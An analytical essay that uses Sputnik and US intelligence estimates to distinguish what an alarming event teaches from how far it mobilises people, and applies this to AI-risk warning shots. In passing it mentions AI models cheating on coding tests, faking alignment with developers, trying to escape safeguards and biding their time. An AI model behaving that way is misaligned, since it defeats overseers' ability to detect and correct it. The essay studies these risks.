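# Sputnik moments: shocks that mobilise governments while telling experts little that is new

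## What a Sputnik moment is

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. It was a polished metal sphere 58 cm across, and for three weeks amateur radio operators around the world could pick up the signal from its transmitter. Soviet engineers had designed its launch rocket as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead between continents.

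A Sputnik moment is a public event, usually a rival's technical success, that sets off a large response. People also use the phrase to claim that an event ought to set off such a response. Sputnik itself had no immediate military use, and experts had expected its launch, but the American response was still large (Lehman 2016, *"Sputnik-like" Events*). Within a year the United States had a civilian space agency (NASA), a military research agency (today's DARPA) and a law that funded the training of scientists and engineers. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, rose by 271% in one year.

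Politicians mostly use the phrase in the second way. Live Science's *What Exactly Is a 'Sputnik Moment'?* reported in 2010 that President Barack Obama and Senator John Kerry had both used it to say that the United States needed to catch up with other countries, above all in clean energy. Energy Secretary Steven Chu named wind power, nuclear reactors and high-speed rail as fields where China was pushing for the lead. These were trends, with no single event like a launch behind them. Commentators used the phrase again in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight AI model, meaning that its developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it.

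The usual definitions assume that the rival really is ahead. Wiktionary's *Sputnik moment* defines the term as the moment when a country "realizes" that it needs to catch up with apparent advances elsewhere. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a wiki page on the history of technology policy, adds that a country often "recognizes" an ability in its competitors that it lacks. In 1957 the Soviets were ahead in the narrow sense that they had a satellite in orbit and the Americans had none until the following January. Whether they were ahead more broadly is less clear. *Bad Idea*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the two satellite programmes were level and that President Eisenhower had fair warning from sources including two National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the agreed written judgements of the US intelligence agencies. CSIS would keep the phrase for cases where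 the United States is secretly ahead, or where a sensational story makes the public overreact and so opens the way to useful policies. But that would make overreaction part of the definition. It seems better to leave the size of the gap out of the definition and assess it case by case.

A warning shot is an event, less severe than the catastrophe it warns of, that reveals a danger or moves people to act on one. The term is common in writing on AI risk, and AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces that use to a 2019 essay by the researcher Paul Christiano. Writers disagree about how much harm the event must cause. The EA Forum's *Warning shot* applies the term only to global catastrophes that make people more concerned about worse ones to come. AISafety.info also records a broader usage, which would include an AI system caught trying to break out of its safeguards before it did any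 damage. Both usages fit the definition above, since a disaster that kills many people can still warn of a larger one.

Other writers define the term by an event's effect on people. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, Kokotajlo (2020) counted an event as a warning shot only if it changed the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had dismissed existential risk from AI (the risk that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects). A commenter replied that by this standard COVID-19 would probably not be a warning shot for pandemics, and that there would likely never be another one for any existential risk. This definition also makes "warning shots change minds" true by definition, so the only uncertainty left is whether any event will ever qualify. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, a 2023 post, avoids this problem by defining its term by how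 concerned people are, whatever the cause. A "Ram" is a point after which concern about AI is so high that extreme measures become possible, "though not inevitable", and either an AI system's failure or a book could bring one about.

Sputnik moments and warning shots differ mainly in how people read the event. In a Sputnik moment, people see the event as proof that a competitor is ahead or catching up, which is how Americans mostly saw Sputnik. In a warning shot, they see it as proof that the technology itself is dangerous, whoever holds it, which is how they mostly saw the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. One event can be read both ways, as ChatGPT arguably was after OpenAI released it in November 2022.

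### Changing beliefs and moving people

An event's evidential value is how far it should change a given observer's belief about a given question. Its mobilising effect is how much money, legislation, organisation and attention it sets in motion. One can't be inferred from the other, because a government that spends billions after an event has not necessarily learned anything from it.

The history of technology policy gives several reasons to resist that inference. In 1995 British doctors began to find the human form of mad cow disease, which had spread among cattle through feed made from meat and bone. The disease had no connection with genetic engineering, and AI Impacts rates its relevance to genetically modified crops as low. Yet between 1996 and 1999 opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries, and national bans added up to a de facto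 moratorium in the EU. The link between the disease and this opposition is uncertain, because AI Impacts also lists the same rise as a result of the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997 and admits that it read some of its sources only lightly. Europeans may well have learned from mad cow disease how far to trust their food regulators, but that is a different question from whether modified crops are safe.

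An event's mobilising effect is also easy to overstate, because a fair estimate has to exclude what would have happened anyway. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did too little harm to measure, and no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades afterwards. But safety regulation was already tightening before the accident, and utilities had already cancelled many planned plants, so the accident doesn't explain the whole halt.

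Other events, or series of findings, provide evidence but mobilise hardly anyone. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites laboratory results in which AI models cheated on coding problems or pretended to share their developers' aims. According to the supplement, people argued fifteen years earlier that the world would surely take notice if anyone caught an AI lying to its creators, but by August 2025 the response had been "a collective shrug".

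### Surprise and the likelihood ratio

Probability theory offers two measures that make evidential value more exact. The first is surprise. If an observer gave an event probability p before it happened, its surprise is log2(1/p) bits. An event with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, one with a probability of one quarter carries 2 bits, and one the observer was certain of carries none.

The second measure is the likelihood ratio, which says how far the event should shift belief in a particular hypothesis H. It is the probability of the event if H is true, divided by its probability if H is false:

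likelihood ratio = P(event | H) / P(event | not H)

To update, the observer multiplies the old odds on H by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, and a ratio of 10 turns even odds into ten to one.

Suppose two Americans in the autumn of 1957, an intelligence analyst and a newspaper reader, both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the Soviets will soon have usable ICBMs. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

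| | Analyst | Newspaper reader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a launch if H is true | 90% | 9% |
| Chance of a launch if H is false | 60% | 1% |
| Overall chance of a launch (p) | 75% | 5% |
| Surprise | 0.42 bits | 4.3 bits |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 9 |
| Belief in H after the launch | 60% | 90% |

The analyst knows that a satellite programme is under way and thinks a launch likely whether or not the Soviets have missiles, so the launch is weak evidence that they do. The reader has heard almost nothing about Soviet rockets. He thinks a launch would be very odd if the Soviets were backward and merely unlikely if they were not, so he moves from even odds to nine to one that they are not backward. Both do the arithmetic correctly, but the launch is stronger evidence for the reader because he knew less beforehand.

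An event can surprise someone without giving her evidence about H, though. A second newspaper reader might think that satellites have nothing to do with missiles, and give the launch a 5% chance whether H is true or false. She would be exactly as surprised as the first reader, at 4.3 bits, but her likelihood ratio would be 1 and her belief in H would stay at 50%. She could want something done about Sputnik without having learned anything about ICBMs.

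Surprise does limit how far an event can raise belief in a hypothesis, because the new belief can never exceed the old belief divided by p. The analyst, who gave the launch a 75% chance, could not have gone from 50% to more than 67%. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point when it lists eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to bring about effective restraint. One is that the event be unexpected, because an observation that somebody fully predicted cannot change that person's beliefs.

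The likelihood ratio also depends on what the observer already expects to see if the hypothesis is true. An observer who has never considered how a dangerous AI would behave has no estimate of P(event | H). *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* raises this as a practical objection to waiting for disasters, since people will experience an accident as a warning only if they already have a picture of the world in which it means something.

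How much Sputnik taught insiders depends on which insiders and which subject one means. Eisenhower's circle learned little new about Soviet rocketry from the launch, but it learned a good deal about the American public from the uproar afterwards. Eisenhower had believed that being first into orbit would mean little, and as CSIS notes, he was wrong.

Forecasters have begun to collect numbers of this sort for AI. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 highly skilled generalist forecasters and drew up 75 questions about possible events. They estimated each question's "Value of Information", meaning how much a forecaster would learn from the answer about whether AI will cause human extinction. Unlike the likelihood ratio, which applies to an event that has happened, this measure applies to a question whose answer nobody knows yet.

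### The hope for a warning shot

A common hope in the debate on AI risk is that an alarming but survivable event will prompt safety measures. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) describes the view that if AI systems improve gradually, smaller failures will alert the world to the problem of systems that seek power against their designers' wishes, and the world will respond adequately. Carlsmith doubts this, because more attention may not produce a solution if the problem is hard. He also expects fewer warning shots as systems become more capable, whether or not the techniques for controlling them have improved. One reason, from Kokotajlo, is that a system clever enough to be dangerous would probably bide its time. If so, a quiet period has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is hardly evidence of safety.

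The hope needs the event to change beliefs about the hazard, and it may change them less than one would think. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a forecasting exercise that asked sceptics about an escalating series of AI disasters, with 100,000 deaths or more than 10 billion dollars in damage. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.10% to 0.25%. That works out at a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, more than the invented analyst's and far less than the invented reader's. (The figure probably understates the evidence a little, since a forecast for the world after such disasters also includes whatever precautions the sceptics expected governments to take.)

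Changed beliefs may in turn leave behaviour alone. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy a very powerful AI. V is the value of the prize, S the share of it that goes to the loser, I the cost of deployment, π the chance that the system turns out safe, and D the loss that each player suffers if it does not:

leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

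follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player rushes to deploy once leading pays better than following. The term with D is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. The race begins when V reaches I / [π(1 − 2S)]. An event that convinced both players that a catastrophe would be ten times worse than they thought would therefore not delay them. Tan concludes that warning shots will fail to slow the race, but the formula doesn't fully support this, because the threshold still depends on π. An event that made the players think their systems less likely to be safe would raise the threshold, and they would wait longer.

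An event can also mobilise a lot of effort toward something other than safety. The If Anyone Builds It supplement notes that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, by terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan, the United States toppled the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. It also gives a hypothetical case in which a terrorist makes a bioweapon with the help of AI, and AI companies respond by asking for permission to build better pandemic-defence AI faster. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht cites the French fortifications that German forces drove around in 1940 as an outdated countermeasure produced by a loud wake-up call. It is particularly doubtful that a rival's success would improve safety. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, if another country matched American military AI, the United States would become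 keener to lead but no more willing to hold back.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, treats turning a warning shot into useful change as an open problem and proposes historical case studies of similar events. Sputnik is a good case for this because the American intelligence estimates from before the launch are now public, so anyone can compare them with later newspaper coverage.

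## What US intelligence knew before the launch and what the launch added

On 24 September 1954, three years before Sputnik, Richard Bissell of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) sent the agency's deputy director a memo about satellites. He thought it "almost certainly feasible" to launch a small one within three years, and he judged the Soviet Union and the United States about equally able to do it. He wanted the United States to launch first and gain the prestige. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) traces the warnings from this memo up to the launch. It quotes the agency's files at length, but it was written for the CIA's own journal and defends the agency's record, so the documents it quotes are more persuasive than its conclusions.

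### The warnings

The International Geophysical Year, a joint programme of earth science that ran from July 1957 to December 1958, gave the United States and the Soviet Union an occasion to launch satellites. Its sponsors called for satellites at a meeting in Rome in October 1954, with American and Soviet representatives present. In May 1955 the National Security Council (NSC), the president's committee for security policy, set out an American satellite programme in NSC 5520. NSC 5520 predicted "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" for whichever nation succeeded first. Nelson Rockefeller, then a special assistant to Eisenhower, wrote that the prestige at stake made this a race "that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower therefore had warning of the political effect as well as of the satellite. Both governments announced their plans that summer.

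In December 1955 the US intelligence agencies jointly estimated, in the CIA's *NIE 11-12-55*, that the Soviets could orbit a "relatively uninstrumented vehicle by 1958". They had little evidence, and reasoned from general Soviet missile activity, American experience with missiles and Soviet ability in related fields. A month later the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence brought the date forward to late 1956 or early 1957, provided the Soviets valued being first and spared no cost or effort. By October 1956 Herbert Scoville, the assistant director for scientific intelligence, believed that the Soviets would make a major effort and could launch early in 1957.

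Some of the clues were misleading. In April 1956 the CIA heard that Leonid Sedov, a prominent Soviet space scientist, had said the satellites might not be ready in time for the Geophysical Year. Its staff couldn't tell whether he was admitting difficulties or trying to slow the Americans down. Other Soviet delegates told a conference that American-built radar would spot their satellite within minutes of launch. CIA analysts assumed they meant the radar watching Kapustin Yar, the known missile range near Stalingrad, and inferred that the launch would take place there. The Soviets instead launched Sputnik from Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, where they had begun building a second range in 1955.

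In March 1957 the agencies returned to the question of a Soviet satellite in NIE 11-5-57, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field*. They wrote that the Soviet Union would probably make a major effort to be the first to orbit a satellite, and that it was capable of orbiting one in 1957. The satellite came last of their 14 numbered conclusions, after missiles against aircraft, ships and cities. In the foreword they described the whole subject as one in which "positive intelligence is minimal".

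Better evidence was on its way. David (2020), in *Starting to Crack a Hard Target*, describes how intercepted Soviet communications revealed the construction at Tyuratam and at Klyuchi, on the Kamchatka Peninsula, near where a missile fired from Tyuratam would come down. In April 1957 analysts concluded that the Soviets might use the two sites within a year, either to test an ICBM or to orbit a satellite. In May an American radar in Turkey tracked two rockets that dropped a first stage and flew on, the first two-stage vehicles that the United States had seen the Soviets launch. They too could have been trials for a missile or for a satellite. (Ryan and Keeley add that on 10 May the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told Eisenhower of evidence about Tyuratam from the U-2 spy plane. David's list of flights appears to rule this out, since no U-2 photographed the site until August.)

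The agency never settled on a launch date. On 5 July Dulles wrote to the deputy secretary of defense, Donald Quarles, that information on the timing was "very sketchy", and his analysts thought they had too little evidence to give a probability. He mentioned 17 September, the centenary of the birth of a founder of Soviet rocketry, as a possible date but gave reasons to doubt it. On 17 July a CIA report quoted a Soviet scientist who had correctly told a colleague that "we will launch it this September or October". But on 30 September another CIA report, from a conference in Washington, quoted a Soviet scientist as saying that the satellite was still undergoing tests. Sputnik was launched on the last day of that conference.

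People at the CIA have since made the record sound firmer. In its introduction to a release of Sputnik documents, the CIA claims that its scientific office reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent. That is hard to reconcile with Dulles's letter of 5 July, which he based on a memo Scoville had sent him on 27 June. Eloise Page, who helped collect scientific intelligence for the agency, went further, saying in an interview years later that by May 1957 "we had everything there was to know", including a launch window from 20 September to 4 October. In her account, Colonel Jack White of the scientific office refused to send this to policymakers because he believed nothing the Soviets said in public. Ryan and Keeley could find no report from before July that gave those months. Page may well have had the right answer by the summer, and the scientific office did commend her unit for its information,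 but hers was one of several conflicting reports and nobody had yet shown that it was the one to trust.

### Why Eisenhower did not hurry

In the autumn of 1955 the administration chose the Naval Research Laboratory's proposed rocket, Vanguard, over the Army's proposal to use its existing Redstone. Two of Vanguard's stages were still under development, so it would not be ready before 1958, a year after the Army's rocket.

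It had several reasons. Vanguard offered better scientific instruments and was an unclassified project, which suited a programme that Eisenhower wanted to present as peaceful. He also wanted to keep military rocket technology out of Soviet sight and to stop satellite work from slowing the missile programme, which had a higher priority. And he wanted other countries to accept that any nation's satellites could pass over any other's territory, because the United States would later need that freedom for reconnaissance satellites. A harmless scientific satellite made a good first case. (For this last purpose a Soviet satellite crossing the United States would arguably serve just as well, so coming second cost him nothing there.)

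None of this required speed, and Eisenhower was lukewarm about the satellite. When the NSC discussed Vanguard's rising cost in May 1956, he remarked that he "had not been notably enthusiastic" about it but could not back out after announcing it. Karl Weber, who wrote the history of the CIA's scientific office, called Vanguard a programme to "reinvent the wheel" and complained that the administration had sought the most useful research tool for the least money while ignoring psychological warfare. Eisenhower defended the policy at his press conference on 9 October 1957, saying that merging the satellite with the military programmes could have put one in orbit already but would have harmed the scientific work and missile development.

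Scoville later blamed the quality of the intelligence. He told CIA trainees in 1961 that this was a case "where we guessed right, but still did not succeed", and he thought that harder facts would have given the warnings more weight. Ryan and Keeley doubt that more detail would have changed Eisenhower's mind, and they are probably right. His reasons for Vanguard did not depend on the Soviet launch date. A firm date in July 1957 would also have left little time to act. Even with the urgency that followed Sputnik, the Army did not orbit the first American satellite until 31 January 1958.

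### A capability is not a prediction

Intelligence officers distinguish strategic warning, which is knowing that an event is likely within some period, from tactical warning, which is knowing when it will happen. Eisenhower had no tactical warning of Sputnik. Shortly beforehand, the CIA picked up signs that the Soviets were about to fire something, but it could not connect those signs to a satellite until after the launch.

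Whether US intelligence gave strategic warning of Sputnik depends on how one reads the word "capable" in its estimates. The sharpest criticism came from inside the CIA, in *A Study of National Intelligence Estimates on the USSR 1950-1957*, signed on 1 May 1958. The study reviewed how some 85 estimates had turned out, many of which its author had helped to write. In a passage that Ryan and Keeley quote, he recalls that he and his colleagues were very proud when the Soviets launched in the year they had named. "Yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite," he adds. They had only estimated that the Soviets could. A separate post-mortem on NIE 11-5-57 found that the agencies had relied "more on educated guesses than on hard facts".

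The reviewer was arguably a little hard on his colleagues. In March 1957 they had judged that the Soviets could launch that year and would probably make a major effort to be first. The American rocket would not be ready before 1958. Anyone who put these points together would have expected a Soviet launch by about the end of 1957, which amounts to strategic warning. But the agencies did not write that conclusion down with a probability, and in July Dulles declined to. Ryan and Keeley, by contrast, overstate what officials knew. They open by asserting that officials knew a Soviet satellite would probably be in orbit by the end of 1957, but concede in a footnote, which fits the documents better, that the scientific office "did not know whether the Soviets would launch a satellite".

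The reviewer also had to decide how to score a passing mention of something that later proved very important. He was inclined to count it as a failure, because it had made too little impression on readers at the time. A satellite in fourteenth place on a list of missiles looks like an example.

Outside writers disagree about how well US intelligence performed. The Space Review's *The spooks and the Sputniks* argues that Sputnik, unlike Pearl Harbor, was not a strategic surprise. In the introduction to David's documents, his publisher writes that the United States "missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the time", including the first ICBM tests and the Sputniks. The two judgements are partly compatible, because American analysts expected a satellite but had no reliable way to predict a particular launch.

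### What the missile test and the satellites showed

General Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, recalled in 2000 that Sputnik had mattered to the president for "what it told us about [Soviet] capabilities for long-range missile attack", not as a threat in itself. US intelligence agencies did change their minds about those capabilities.

US intelligence agencies had begun bringing forward their estimates of when the Soviets would have an ICBM well before any launch. A CIA briefing of 11 December 1957, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, lists the earlier estimates. In October 1954 the agencies thought the Soviets could have an ICBM ready for series production in about 1963, or in 1960 at the earliest. By December 1955 they had moved this to 1960-61. In March 1957 they kept the same years but applied them to a first military unit equipped with prototypes. In December 1957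 they brought the date for that first unit forward to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They gave their reasons in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (SNIE 11-10-57), a Special National Intelligence Estimate, the type written for urgent questions. Both 1957 estimates refer to a first unit equipped with prototypes, so the two-year change between them did not come from a new definition.

Some of the credit given to Sputnik belongs to an earlier missile test. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the country had successfully tested an ICBM, and Pravda printed the text the next day as *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957). When a congressional subcommittee asked the CIA about the claim, the agency's deputy director could neither confirm nor deny it. By 18 September the intelligence agencies had concluded, in the CIA's *Evaluation of Evidence Concerning Soviet ICBM Flight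 Tests* (1957), that the Soviet Union had "probably flight tested" ICBM vehicles, meaning two rockets fired from Tyuratam on 21 August and 7 September. Five days later, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Dulles told the NSC that further evidence had come in.

In March 1957 the US intelligence agencies wrote that they had "no direct evidence" of a Soviet ICBM, although they assumed that one was under development. Six months later, and more than two weeks before Sputnik, they thought the Soviets had probably flown two. But they knew very little about the rockets' range, accuracy or type beyond Soviet statements and what they could infer from the length of the test range, about 3,500 nautical miles (6,500 km).

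The satellites helped US intelligence agencies estimate what Soviet rockets could do. A heavier satellite needs a more powerful rocket, and a rocket's power determines how far it can throw a warhead of a given weight. In December the agencies did these calculations for Sputnik 1 and for Sputnik 2, which the Soviets launched on 3 November.

| | Sputnik 1 | Sputnik 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, according to the Soviets | 185 lb (84 kg) | 1,120 lb (508 kg) |
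| Rocket needed | Two stages, with 100 and 35 metric tons of thrust | The same rocket plus a third stage, or two stages with about twice the thrust in the first |
| Range of such a two-stage rocket with a 2,000 lb (907 kg) warhead | 3,800-4,500 nautical miles (7,000-8,300 km) | 5,000-6,000 nautical miles (9,300-11,100 km) with the larger first stage |

To reach every important target in the United States from well-protected sites, the Soviets would need a missile with a range of about 5,500 nautical miles. With a range of 3,800, they could reach the most distant targets only from the Chukotsk Peninsula, in the far north-east of Siberia. Sputnik 2 was therefore more informative than Sputnik 1, because a two-stage rocket powerful enough to lift it could also carry a warhead to any part of the country.

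The inference depended on how many stages Sputnik 2's rocket had. Soviet scientists had said unofficially that it had three, in which case the smaller first stage would have been enough. The agencies could not tell whether this was true, and they admitted that the calculation was their only evidence of the larger first stage. Most of them still thought that the Soviets were going straight for a 5,500-mile missile. The Army's intelligence chief dissented. He pointed out that his colleagues had taken the satellites' weights from Soviet announcements, and he saw no reason to believe the Soviets about the weights but not about the stages. He expected the first missile to have a range of at least 3,800 to 4,500 miles.

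The satellites provided little or no evidence about a missile's accuracy or its warhead's ability to survive re-entry. The agencies wanted to know whether a Soviet missile could land within 5 nautical miles of its target half the time. Putting a satellite into orbit takes much less precision if the exact orbit doesn't matter, and the agencies believed that the guidance in the Soviets' existing 700-mile missiles was already better than a satellite required. A satellite launch also does not test whether a warhead can survive its return through the atmosphere, as the agencies had noted in March, before the first launch. By December they still had no intelligence on which kind of heat-resistant nose cone the Soviets were developing, and they based their view that re-entry would not delay the programme on American experience.

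Sputnik made the August test harder to interpret. In September the agencies had treated the two Tyuratam firings as probable ICBM tests. After October, the firings could also be explained as trials of the satellite rocket, since the Soviets would hardly have launched a satellite without testing the rocket first. The intelligence chief of the Joint Staff, which serves the heads of the armed services, concluded that the August and September rockets had mainly been rehearsals for the Sputniks and that the real ICBM test programme had not yet begun. His colleagues thought this made little practical difference, because the first few flights of an ICBM would test propulsion, stage separation and rough guidance, as would flights of a satellite rocket. They dated the ICBM test programme from 21 August.

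The agencies then had to estimate how long the tests would take. They thought the Soviets would need 20 to 50 flights and could reach a rate of three or four a month. At that rate, 20 flights take five to seven months and 50 take twelve to seventeen. Counting from December 1957, the tests would finish between May 1958 and May 1959, close to the window the agencies chose. This estimate made sense only if the missile was ready for flight tests, as the August firings suggested, and if its engines worked. On the second point, the Army's intelligence chief said that a date between mid-1958 and mid-1959 depended on assuming that a rocket suited to an ICBM had launched the Sputniks.

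The August test and the satellites both contributed to the new date, and their effects are hard to separate exactly. The briefers of 11 December attributed the change to "impressive Soviet testing", weighed against the country's long experience with missiles. This testing included launches at Kapustin Yar, where the Soviets had fired a new 1,000-mile missile seven times since June and launched 22 missiles of various ranges in August alone. Without the Sputniks, the agencies would probably still have moved the date, but with much less confidence in the engines.

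### Verdicts on the satellite, the missile date and the missile force

Eisenhower and his senior intelligence officials learned little about the satellite from the launch beyond its date. Suppose the invented analyst who gave a launch a 75% chance spread that chance evenly over the 26 weeks from July to December 1957. A launch at some point in that half-year carries 0.42 bits of surprise for him, and a launch in the first week of October carries 5.1. The extra surprise comes only from the timing, and the choice of week is no evidence about Soviet rockets. Few people were in this analyst's position. In January 1958 CIA staff found no record that the agency had given its satellite estimate to the congressional committees it briefed on missiles, although the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee said that the agency had kept senior members completely informed.

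Insiders did learn something about when the first Soviet ICBM might be ready. They learned from the August test that the Soviets were probably flying long-range rockets, and from the Sputniks that the engines were powerful. It is less clear whether they drew the right date from this. The reviewer of May 1958 listed the old forecast of 1960-61 among the agencies' bad estimates, but warned that comparing an estimate with a later one shows only whether the two agree. His caution was justified, because when the CIA (1958) re-examined the evidence in November, it ruled out a first capability in 1958 and thought the second half of 1959 more likely, only months before the old window opened. By that reckoning, the agencies were right to bring the date forward but had brought it somewhat too far forward. The Joint Staff's intelligence chief, who had held out for about mid-1959, was closer.

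The launches provided essentially no evidence about the size of the future Soviet force. The agencies nevertheless estimated in December that the Soviets could probably have 100 ICBMs about a year after the first 10, and 500 two or at most three years after the first 10. To see whether the Soviet economy could support a force of 500, they assumed 50 launching sites, a peak output of about 40 missiles a month and several ways of basing them, from trains to underground launchers. They put the cost at 2.2 to 3.5 billion dollars and concluded that the economy could bear it. But they had "selected arbitrarily" the figures of 500 missiles and 50 sites, and they had no evidence that the Soviets were planning such a programme.

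US intelligence agencies had no direct evidence of ICBM production or operational launch sites. David reports that in 1957 the government's missile intelligence committee had almost no data on Soviet missile factories, and that after a good set of photographs in August no U-2 returned to Tyuratam until 1959. The agencies also circulated the conclusions of the December estimate separately from the discussion. Officials who saw only the conclusions could read that the figures of 10 and 500 missiles were arbitrary thresholds, but not that the agencies had no evidence of a plan to build 500. In November 1958 the CIA still had to explain that the numbers did not represent Soviet goals. An engineer could estimate a rocket's power from the two satellites, but not how many missiles the Soviet government would decide to build.

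## How a fact known to a few becomes a public crisis

Officials who had read the secret estimates learned little about satellites from Sputnik, but the launch changed what everyone else knew, and so what each politician could assume the others knew. Soon afterwards, a senator demanded a special session of Congress.

### Knowing what others know

A person may want to join a protest only if the crowd is big enough to make arrest unlikely. In *Rational Ritual*, the game theorist Michael Chwe (2001) studies such coordination problems, in which each person wants to act only if others do. He argues that people solve them with common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

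In his example, two colleagues, a man and a woman, are standing at opposite ends of a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to them to come for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. If the man can't tell whether the woman heard, he stays on. If he sees her look up but doesn't know whether she saw him, he still stays on, because she may think he missed the shout and stay on herself. Eye contact removes the doubt, since each then sees that the other has noticed.

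The same message can have different effects depending on how it reaches people. In 1996 callers for Bob Dole's presidential campaign telephoned more than 10,000 voters in Iowa to attack a rival's tax plan. A spokesman defended the calls by saying they matched the campaign's television advertisements. But a voter who took a call had little idea who else had taken one, while television viewers know that others are watching. Chwe describes how Egypt's government used this difference. In 1977 President Sadat tried to raise the price of bread, and riots broke out. The government later made the loaves gradually smaller instead. Every customer could notice the change without knowing how many others had noticed.

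People don't think through endless layers of "she knows that I know", as critics often point out, but they don't need to. Anyone watching a national broadcast can see at once that it is public.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* applies the same idea to danger. It starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. When all three were real students, five of the eight groups did nothing, even after the smoke had made them cough. Each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, so each saw two people who looked calm.

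Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people are badly wrong about what others believe. Chwe cites a larger case from a 1972 survey, in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation but 72% thought most white people in their area did.

Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, because so many alarms are false. Yet an alarm is much more effective at getting people to leave the building, because they know they won't look foolish for responding to it. One commenter replied that smoke is public too, and that people obey alarms because schools have drilled them since childhood. This is a good objection, because besides all knowing that an event has happened, people need to expect the same thing of each other afterwards. Chwe allows for this when he writes that common knowledge depends on shared symbols, which let each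 person know how the others will understand a message.

### Ten legislators

Suppose an intelligence officer briefs ten legislators separately and convinces each of them that their country needs an emergency missile programme. Proposing one with too little support would damage a career, so each will act only if at least five of the others will. None of them knows who else was briefed.

If each of the ten legislators gives any one colleague a 30% chance of acting, independently of the rest, the chance that at least five of the other nine will act is about 10%. So all ten stay idle even though they agree. If each gave a colleague a 50% chance, the chance of enough support would also be 50%, and at 80% it would be 98%. Their willingness to act depends heavily on what they expect each other to do, and the briefings did not change those expectations.

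More private briefings may not help. Suppose the officer visits again and privately tells each legislator that the other nine are convinced too. Legislator A now knows that B is convinced. But A doesn't know that B has heard about the rest, and if B hasn't, B won't act. A can reason the same way about every other colleague, so A won't act either. A third round of visits would only push the doubt back another step.

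Then a foreign satellite passes overhead and every newspaper puts it on the front page. The ten may learn nothing new about missiles from this, in which case its likelihood ratio on that question is 1. But each now knows that the other nine have seen the headlines, and that those nine know the same about everyone else. If each takes the headlines as the signal to act and expects the others to do the same, all ten can now act safely.

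A public event makes it possible for legislators to act together, but it doesn't ensure that they will. If each still expects the others to do nothing, doing nothing remains the sensible choice for everybody. They also need a reason to think that this is the moment to act, such as a party leader's speech or a bill that is ready to sign.

The result also depends on whether anyone is willing to go first. Suppose instead that one of ten legislators would act alone, another would act if one other did, a third if two others did, and so on up to nine. The first acts, so the second does too, and eventually all ten have acted. If the first had also needed one other to act, nobody would have acted. Two legislatures with almost identical opinions could therefore respond to the same shock in opposite ways, which is one reason such responses are hard to predict.

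### When repetition replaces evidence

The ten legislators had made up their minds before the satellite went up. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a process, called an availability cascade, in which people form their beliefs after the event. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. When some people voice alarm after a striking event, their talk brings the danger more easily to mind. The danger then seems more plausible, and more people voice alarm.

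In an informational cascade, people who know little about the subject join the alarm because they take other people's apparent beliefs as a guide. In a reputational cascade, people join to win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately think. The two usually reinforce each other.

An informational cascade can run on very little evidence. Suppose people speak in turn about whether a danger is real, each starting from even odds and holding a private clue that is right two times out of three. If the first two speakers both say yes, the odds on the danger are four to one. A third speaker whose own clue points to no still faces odds of two to one in favour, so he says yes as well. The fourth speaker learns nothing from his answer and says yes for the same reason. After fifty speakers, all fifty yes votes rest on the first two clues. If the danger is not real, there is a one in nine chance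 that both of those clues are wrong. Kuran and Sunstein stress that joining an informational cascade is not irrational.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades to advance their own agendas "availability entrepreneurs". These people draw attention to a problem and promote a particular interpretation of it. Kuran and Sunstein think such campaigns often do good by forcing a debate on a neglected problem, but sometimes do great harm by spreading a false belief.

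The two accounts lead to different predictions. If common knowledge is the main cause of the crisis, many people should have been worried before the event and become readier to act on that worry afterwards. If a cascade is the main cause, private worry should rise after the event as people talk about it more, and people with good information of their own should be the hardest to sway. If people go along mainly to protect their reputations, their public statements should sound more alarmed than their private opinions. Different groups can follow different patterns after the same event, as they probably did in 1957.

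### October 1957

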